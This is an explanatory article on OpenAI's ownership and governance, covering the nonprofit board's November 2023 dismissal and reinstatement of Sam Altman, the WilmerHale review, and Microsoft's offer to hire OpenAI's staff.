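# Investors and the nonprofit board at OpenAI: the November 2023 crisis and the 2025 restructuring

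## How OpenAI was owned and controlled before November 2023

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. The nonprofit has legally controlled the business ever since, although investors supplied nearly all the money that built it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. In October 2025, after investors made funding conditional on the change, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Both episodes bear on whether a board with a duty to a mission can resist the investors who fund the work.

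### The nonprofit of 2015

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated in Delaware on December 8, 2015 as a nonstock corporation, so it has no shares and therefore no owners. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes its founding papers. Under its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI, Inc. exists to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit, and not for anyone's private gain. Its property is irrevocably dedicated to those purposes. If it dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to government.

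The wording of the purpose later changed. Not for Private Gain, a 2025 open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes OpenAI's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

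The signatories trace the nonprofit form to a worry about Google. Three of the founders, Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want a company that answers to shareholders to build the technology first. But Altman also wrote in a 2015 email that the technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would get startup-like pay if it succeeded. The tension between the mission and the staff's financial hopes therefore dates back to the organization's beginnings.

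### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donations were not enough. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, according to the signatories. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI says it estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, more than seventy times as much. Most of that would go to computing and talented staff.

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a business beneath the nonprofit, a partnership called OpenAI LP with about 100 employees. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs a partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, who contribute money or work and receive a share of the profit. The business later became a limited liability company, but the chain of command stayed the same. According to a 2023 passage from OpenAI's website, reproduced in a follow-up letter also from Not for Private Gain (2025),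 the nonprofit wholly owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to govern the business.

The arrangement was unusual because it capped investors' returns, hence the name "capped-profit company". OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. It expected lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated each one in advance with the investor. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

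TechCrunch gave the example at the time of someone who invests $10 million with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The cap has no effect until the stake has returned $1 billion. If the stake's share of profit came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If it came to $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake.

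The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts the cap on Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial $1 billion investment, or $100 billion. Shortly before Microsoft invested, its finance chief, Amy Hood, discussed the cap in an email of July 14, 2019 to chief executive Satya Nadella and other executives. She observed that it was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", as GeekWire reported from court exhibits. She also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from sales of Azure, its cloud computing service, which were not capped.

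The email is public because Musk, who had left the nonprofit's board in February 2018, later sued OpenAI and Microsoft. A judge dismissed the suit in May 2026 after an advisory jury found that he had filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The email comes from a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case, but Hood was writing to colleagues about a deal her own company wanted and had no obvious reason to play down the cap.

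Her remark is compatible with OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI had said that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. A cap of 100 times would then leave most of the wealth with the nonprofit. The cap was meant for that extraordinary outcome. Otherwise, an investor subject to it had much the same reasons to want profit as a shareholder in any startup.

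### Who held what in November 2023

Staff and venture capital firms were two of the four kinds of holder with a claim on the business by late 2023. Staff held profit participation units, which OpenAI gave them in place of ordinary shares and which entitled them to a share of future profit. Venture capital firms including Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had bought in through tender offers, according to *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023). In a tender offer, an outside investor buys shares or units from existing holders, who in this case were mostly staff. Khosla was also among the investors OpenAI named in 2019. Another tender offer, at a valuation of $86 billion, was expected when the board acted in November 2023.

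| Holder | Claim on profit | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Everything above the caps | Complete: its directors chose their own colleagues and successors |
| Microsoft | A capped share | No seat and no vote, but an approval right over structural changes |
| Venture investors | Capped shares, largely from tender offers | No seats |
| Staff | Capped profit participation units | None as holders, though three executives were directors |

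A larger claim on OpenAI's profit did not bring more votes for directors, so ownership percentages mattered less than they would in an ordinary company. The venture investors' formal position was particularly weak. Mathews, who had reviewed investment materials from earlier that year, found no equivalent of a "key man" clause, which usually protects investors when a named executive leaves.

### The board's duty and its power to remove

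In most companies, shareholders can vote out directors whose decisions they think are bad. OpenAI's investors had no such vote, so they had little recourse against the board, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis.

The directors also did not owe investors the usual duty. Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that, because the board served the nonprofit, each director had to act to further its mission, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." The operating agreement of the business, which bound every investor and employee, also put the duty to the mission and the charter ahead of any obligation to generate a profit. On its website, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose all their money and would be wise to view their investment in the spirit of a donation, a warning that heise online's *Investments are donations* later reported.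 The same notice said that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

Taken literally, this meant that the directors could lawfully make a decision that ruined the investors, if they judged in good faith that the mission required it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the duty to the mission, but an investor who had merely lost money could not invoke it. It was much less clear what the duty required in a given case, which left the board with wide latitude and little guidance. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) asked what loyalty to the corporation means for a board whose charter declares a primary duty "to humanity". Loyalty typically requires freedom from conflicts of interest, the firm wrote, and conflicts did not appear to have been the problem at OpenAI.

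In 2019 OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Accounts of the directors' financial interests in 2023 differ slightly. Altman told Congress that the independent directors held no equity, while Mathews wrote that nobody on the board could have a financial interest.

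The power to remove directors came from the nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016, which are in the OpenAI registration file. A nonprofit corporation often has members who elect its board, much as shareholders do. At OpenAI the directors were the only members, so only they could elect or remove a director, with or without cause. They could do this without a meeting or notice if a majority signed a written consent.

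It was harder for the directors to act quickly as a board than as members. Without a meeting, a board decision needed every director's written consent, and a special meeting required forty-eight hours' notice to each director, even by telephone or email. But four of the six directors could, as members, remove the other two by written consent. The four would then be the whole board and could unanimously dismiss an officer the same day, without telling anyone else in advance.

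This account is based on the 2016 bylaws, which may have changed by 2023. They allowed at most seven directors, but the board had eight in March 2019, so at least that clause had presumably changed. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, written after the dismissal, still relied on the 2016 bylaws for the central point, the majority's right to add or remove directors.

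Legal60's *Lessons From OpenAI* lists six board members on November 17, 2023. Three worked for the company: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Altman had told Congress in May that the board was majority independent, but by November it was evenly split.

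Several departures had reduced the board to six members. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, left over a potential conflict of interest, since his wife and brother-in-law had been deeply involved in starting Anthropic, a direct competitor. Toner, who had once worked with Open Philanthropy, may have replaced him. Will Hurd, a former congressman who had joined by the end of 2021, resigned to pursue his political career. Reid Hoffman, an investor, and Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, both directors since at least 2019, had also left. Had Hurd, Hoffman and Zilis stayed, a majority would have required five of nine votes instead of four of six. Two of the six remaining directors were Altman and his closest ally.

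### Microsoft's money and its data centers

Those four votes gave no control over the computers. In its first years OpenAI could shop around for them. It started on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. In 2016 Altman negotiated $50 million of computing from Microsoft over three years, and OpenAI switched. When Microsoft balked in 2017 at the cost of a much larger project, a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, OpenAI took the work to Google. Microsoft's investments ended that freedom. GeekWire gives their terms from the court exhibits:

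- In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology.
- In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023.
- In January 2023 it invested $10 billion, weeks after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success.

Microsoft committed a total of $13 billion but received no seat on the board, which "still called all the shots," according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*.

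OpenAI's daily operations, however, depended on Microsoft. Jeremy Kahn, a colleague whom Mathews quotes, described OpenAI in November 2023 as "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centers to train and run its models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later confirmed the substance of this, writing that three years earlier the company had relied on a single compute provider. OpenAI needs computing capacity to make new models and to serve all its customers, so a supplier that provides all of it can seriously damage the business without casting a vote.

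There are signs that the dependence shaped decisions well before the crisis, even though the founding documents of OpenAI's business put the mission ahead of profit. While the two companies were negotiating the 2021 investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". People raising money do write such things, so this is only weak evidence. A deposition by Mira Murati, then the executive in charge of partnerships, carries more weight. According to notes she made in 2022, the goal people inside OpenAI cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said the company had to reach it to justify the next investment. OpenAI then expanded its sales effort. Murati's account of what the Microsoft executives wanted is secondhand, but it shows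 what OpenAI's staff believed the money depended on, and they acted on that belief.

Kahn thought this arrangement came close to giving Microsoft control. By taking most of its cash and computing from one corporation, OpenAI was "essentially handing control to Microsoft", whatever the formal documents provided. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguished influence from control in its March 2025 decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*. It accepted that Microsoft had gained "material influence" through the 2019 investment, as City AM's *CMA clears probe into Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* reported, but did not consider that this had grown into de facto control. The CMA was applying merger law to the partnership as it stood in 2025, so its decision is not a ruling on November 2023, but the distinction fits the earlier period fairly well. Microsoft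 could not appoint a director or dismiss an executive, and under the contract of the time the board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

With four signatures, the directors could use the board's authority without anyone else's approval. They could decide who ran the company, what it paid out and, in principle, whether investors ever received a return. But that authority did not give them another source of computing, a replacement for Microsoft's capital, or a way to stop roughly 750 employees, many of whom held units they hoped to sell, from leaving.

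## The dismissal of Sam Altman and his return five days later

Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document on Thursday, November 16, 2023. It ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). The public first learned about the following days from press reports. Most of the participants later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and their accounts correct those reports on several points, above all Murati's part in the dismissal and the board's talks with a competitor.

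### The dismissal

The directors told Murati that evening, which left her less than a day to prepare. GeekWire found in the court filings that on Friday she called Nadella and Scott at Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. The board had not consulted Microsoft. It told Altman at noon Pacific time and published its announcement immediately afterward.

OpenAI (2023) gave a single reason for the dismissal, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their responsibilities. The announcement gave no example of anything he had misstated or withheld. It also said that Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job at the company. Brockman, who lost his seat on the board as well, resigned within hours and complained that the board had left him out of the decision, according to Fortune (2023).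 SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures that day, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Sutskever had misjudged how the staff would react to Altman's dismissal. One published account claimed he had expected them to cheer. Under oath on October 1, 2025, he denied this but said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

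*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting soon afterward between OpenAI's executives and the board. Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

Sutskever testified that the executives argued OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, and she put it even more directly than that. The directors' duty to the mission gave her some support. Sutskever, whose vote had been needed to dismiss Altman, could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he did not think these were such circumstances.

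### The talks with Anthropic

That weekend the directors also considered a merger with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He thought this happened on Saturday, November 18, or possibly Sunday, and did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call. They then spoke with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, both of whom had worked at OpenAI.

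According to reports in 2023, Dario Amodei refused to negotiate. But Sutskever recalled that Anthropic expressed excitement about the idea and also raised practical obstacles, which ended the discussions after an extremely short time. He did not know what the obstacles were.

The proposal made Sutskever "very unhappy". He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. In a more restrained account, Toner testified that a merger was "worth considering among our set of difficult options", and that the board also discussed making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, as Field and Lopatto (2026) recorded in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

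Sutskever was not a neutral witness on this point, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But both accounts place the merger talks after the dismissal, so they do not support the idea that the directors removed Altman in order to merge.

### Emmett Shear and the staff letter

By Sunday the directors were also discussing Altman's return. Starting early that evening, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, according to Field. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. During the night he asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman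 offered to walk away if that would help, but he also asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

If he was right, the directors had wavered only in private. In their statement that Sunday, they called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and complained that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Overnight they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft meanwhile announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.

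Toner testified that Murati, the interim chief executive, did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision to dismiss Altman. In Toner's view, Murati could have done much of that herself by telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor in the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would decide it.

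Murati explained her position differently, testifying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had been neither trustworthy in its process nor transparent about its reasons, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). This is consistent with her complaints about Altman, since she could think he managed badly and still believe that removing him would wreck the company.

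On Monday, November 20, about 700 employees threatened in a letter to quit and join Altman at Microsoft, and more than 750 eventually signed it. Murati was the first signatory. The signatories criticized the directors for replacing her "against the best interests of the company". The depositions show that she had also supplied most of the written evidence against Altman, although to readers in 2023 she looked like a straightforward ally of his.

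Sutskever also signed the letter, which left three directors supporting the dismissal. They were still a majority of the four-member board, so the bylaws did not require them to back down. Murati had told Altman that the letter would not matter because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and mentioned Sutskever's signature.

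### The agreement of November 21

On Tuesday Shear talked with the remaining directors while Altman went over names for a new board with Microsoft's executives. That morning the plan was a board of five. By the end of the day the parties had settled on three people:

- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair;
- Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary;
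- D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay.

Altman would be chief executive again, and Taylor would handle an investigation into his dismissal. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. By Wednesday, November 22, Shear had welcomed it as the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", Fortune reported.

Altman had to make concessions. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat, and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that Summers would be deciding Altman's future, Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this". Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Murati would return to her old post and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

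At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included the departure of the old board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate. The directors did agree to take him back, but by then nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

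### Sutskever's memo and Murati's evidence

Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a long time. He said at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The run of departures before November 2023 made it feasible.

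Sutskever then discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way "to make them disappear." A second memo criticized Brockman.

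Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had also heard other claims in the memo only from her, including one that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman had once run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Murati had heard that from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with him. The memo listed several people the directors could consult, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of consulting them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

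One charge in the memo was that Altman had lied to Murati about the legal opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive, on whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or whether Altman had opposed the review.

Murati testified under oath that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from the review, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). This appears to be the same episode, so the charge has a firsthand witness to what Altman said, which the memo alone could not provide.

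Murati had also raised complaints with Altman directly. She wrote in a document dated September 30, 2022, apparently shared with him, that "constant panic" over projects and people produced chaos. In her recorded testimony, she objected to his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she called her concerns "completely management related".

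### What the directors had seen for themselves

Toner and McCauley also had their own grievances. Toner testified that Sutskever and Murati had added substantially to the board's existing concerns about Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of board processes. She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act.

The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said publicly in May 2024 that the directors learned of it on Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She and McCauley later testified that they had received no advance notice and had found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board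 not being very informed about things."

Zilis, who was still a director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern. Musk's side called her as a witness and his lawyers represented her, but on this point her account matches Toner's and McCauley's.

According to one court filing, Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said that the board "had been talking for months" about building a chat product. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. The dispute is over how much that mattered. If ChatGPT was a minor demonstration, not telling the directors looks like ordinary informality. But they were supposed to judge whether OpenAI's decisions served the mission, and they could not do that for a release they had not heard of.

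The directors' other complaints concerned more specific statements and omissions:

- **The OpenAI Startup Fund.** The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned this $175 million investment fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. He said that he did not benefit from it. Field and Lopatto summarized the testimony as making his lack of candor about the fund a primary reason for the dismissal.
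- **Safety approvals for GPT-4.** Hagey's account has Altman telling the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
- **Toner's article.** In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign from the board, but that director denied ever having said so.

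The last incident was probably the easiest for the directors to judge, since they could ask the colleague concerned. It was also awkward for them because Sutskever thought Toner's article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI to publish, and he had at one point supported her removal.

McCauley made the broadest accusation, testifying that employees across the company had copied Altman's lying, producing "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". Altman denied fostering such a culture. He spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but said he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

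Altman had an interest in giving that answer, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats because of him. Sutskever and Murati are harder to dismiss as hostile witnesses. Both signed the letter to bring Altman back, and Sutskever's remaining stake gave him a financial reason to protect OpenAI, yet both stood by the substance of their criticism under oath. Their testimony makes it likely that the directors had real grounds for distrust, although it does not prove every charge in the memo.

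### The WilmerHale review

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board (Taylor and Summers) hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with executives and former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on March 8, 2024.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman caused the dismissal. It found that the cause was not concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. The directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilize the company. They acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the board had acted within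 its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

These two conclusions are consistent, because the directors were free either to dismiss Altman or to keep him. Neither establishes whether he misled them. The summary describes the November 17 announcement as an accurate account of the directors' decision and reasons, but that finding concerns what they believed, and the summary does not go through the individual charges.

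Some of the directors' examples involved safety reviews, but their complaint in those cases was about whether they could rely on what Altman told them, which WilmerHale could reasonably classify as a matter of trust rather than safety. The evidence supports a dispute about oversight, because a part-time board depends on its chief executive for information and these directors had concluded that they could not trust what Altman gave them. It does not support the popular view that the board stopped Altman because a particular model was too dangerous or because OpenAI was growing too fast.

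The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board expressed full confidence in both men, and Altman rejoined it along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

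Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, and Altman had proposed them, though this does not show that they steered the review. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too far removed from the process to judge the investigation's integrity.

Outsiders cannot judge the review either, because OpenAI released only a summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair, because OpenAI had not told the public what really happened. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report. Altman recalled that the directors who joined after the review had received oral briefings on its details, but a person involved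 disputed this.

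## Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff

Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal and heard about it only minutes before he did. But its offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave them somewhere else to do the same work. After that, the directors could not keep Altman out without the risk of losing most of the staff to a corporation with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

### From a private plan to a public offer

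At 7:42 on Saturday morning, November 18, less than twenty hours after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, Nadella sent him a message from Brad Smith, which Altman acknowledged with "kk". GeekWire found Smith's message among the court exhibits. Smith wrote that Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., with RAI standing for "responsible artificial intelligence", and could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

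Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by the morning after the dismissal. Smith's message shows that the subsidiary was still a plan on Saturday evening, and Microsoft could easily have dropped it.

Nadella made that harder around midnight on Sunday, after the directors had chosen Shear, by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab at Microsoft and promising them "the resources needed for their success" (Fortune, 2023). On Tuesday, Scott said publicly that if OpenAI did not reinstate Altman, Microsoft would hire every OpenAI employee who resigned and match their pay, according to a report by The Information quoted in Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. By then, more than 700 employees had signed the letter threatening to follow Altman.

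Nadella has consistently described the offer as defensive. In his deposition he called it "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave for Microsoft's competitors. Field and Lopatto noted that at the trial he recalled how what "started off as, essentially, a bunch of people leaving" had turned into talk of a new company. He wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding one, or from joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Siegler adds that leaders at Google and Meta were calling the two men that weekend.

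His fear is easy to believe, because each company depended on the other. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire's report of the testimony. If OpenAI's researchers scattered, Microsoft would lose much of what it had paid for.

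### What hiring the staff would have cost

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that absorbing OpenAI's team would have cost roughly $25 billion. At the trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. Both figures appear in a text exchange from the day before Scott's public promise. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with his vested units (those he had already earned). Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, and Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*, also report the exchange. It was uncertain whether Microsoft would want to hire Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss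 Altman.

The $25 billion estimate probably covered all of the staff's equity, vested and unvested. Lightcap wrote of paying for their equity in general, and the $4 billion he added for Sutskever was for vested units. GeekWire, however, describes the $25 billion as enough to match the staff's compensation and their unvested equity, which employees normally forfeit when they leave.

Siegler notes that buyers in earlier sales of units had valued all of OpenAI at $29 billion, and he infers that Microsoft was treating the employees' units as if they were the whole company. The match is more likely a coincidence. The tender offer that staff were expecting valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that valuation, $25 billion is 29% of the company and $29 billion is 34%, which are plausible shares for staff when Microsoft and venture investors also held large claims.

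Either sum was about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. For roughly 750 employees, $25 billion averages more than $30 million each, although actual holdings were very uneven. Employees who might have hesitated to give up their units for Altman's sake would no longer have had to give them up.

Lightcap was still an executive at OpenAI, which the directors controlled, but he was helping its dismissed chief executive and its largest investor work out the cost of moving its staff elsewhere.

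### Why Microsoft could have continued the work

Employees who left for a new startup would have had to find computers and investors, and they would have had no right to use the models they had built at OpenAI. At Microsoft, they would have had computers, funding and the right to use those models.

Microsoft had a license to use OpenAI's technology and sell products based on it, and the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). A filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, says the license had grown with each investment. In 2021 it covered the models OpenAI developed during the agreement, and from 2023 it covered all of OpenAI's intellectual property from before or during the agreement, except AGI. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had taken too much, but Nadella's testimony supports the filing's main points. He said access to the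 technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Microsoft also owned the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models.

The license let Microsoft keep selling products based on OpenAI's existing models even if OpenAI collapsed, but Microsoft needed researchers to develop the next ones, and hiring OpenAI's staff would have supplied them. Siegler compares the plan with Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the startup Inflection, in which Microsoft hired much of the team without buying the company. Such deals usually include a license to the startup's technology, but Microsoft already had one from OpenAI.

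Nadella said much of this publicly. In an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them, around them". Musk's lawyers presented the remark as evidence of control. Nadella explained at the trial that "below" meant computing, "around" meant the interface through which customers use the models, and "above" meant products such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. He said he had wanted to reassure customers that their services would survive if OpenAI did not. That motive is believable, but OpenAI's directors would also have learned from the same facts that Microsoft could manage without them.

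There were still reasons to doubt that Microsoft would go through with the offer. OpenAI's other investors might have sued if the staff's departure made their claims worthless. Siegler expects that Microsoft would have paid them to prevent this, taking the total well above $30 billion, and he suspects that Microsoft also worried about regulators. Nobody knows how these problems would have turned out. The directors had a few days to decide, during which they saw a public announcement from Nadella and a letter from nearly the entire staff.

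### The board's options before and after the offer

Before Microsoft's offer, the board could expect to lose some of the staff, perhaps many, if it refused to reinstate Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. But they had no single place to go. Some would have joined Google or other competitors, some might have followed Altman into a startup that needed time to raise money, and others would probably have stayed for their units. The nonprofit would have kept the models, its contract with Microsoft and part of its workforce, and a new chief executive could have started to rebuild. Directors who believed that Altman was misleading them could have found that loss acceptable.

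After the offer, if OpenAI's board refused to reinstate Altman, most of the staff might move together to Microsoft, where they could continue their work with their pay protected. Microsoft was responsible to its shareholders, as Nadella testified. Its directors had no charter that put the mission ahead of profit, and no nonprofit could dismiss its executives. Altman would have led the new lab, so he would have continued the work while OpenAI's board lost whatever power it had to supervise him. The board would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company might have had hardly anyone left to develop its famous product.

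Reinstating Altman therefore became the better of two bad options, even for a director who thought the dismissal was justified. The nonprofit would keep its legal authority over the business and its staff. The directors could also ask for concessions in return for resigning, as they did, but they would have little to bargain with if they waited until the staff left.

Toner described much the same reasoning under oath. She said the offer to hire Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She also said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

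Toner had earlier told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That argument is strongest if destroying the company would stop or slow work that the directors no longer trusted its leaders to do safely. Under Microsoft's plan, OpenAI could have collapsed while the work continued under the same leaders with less oversight.

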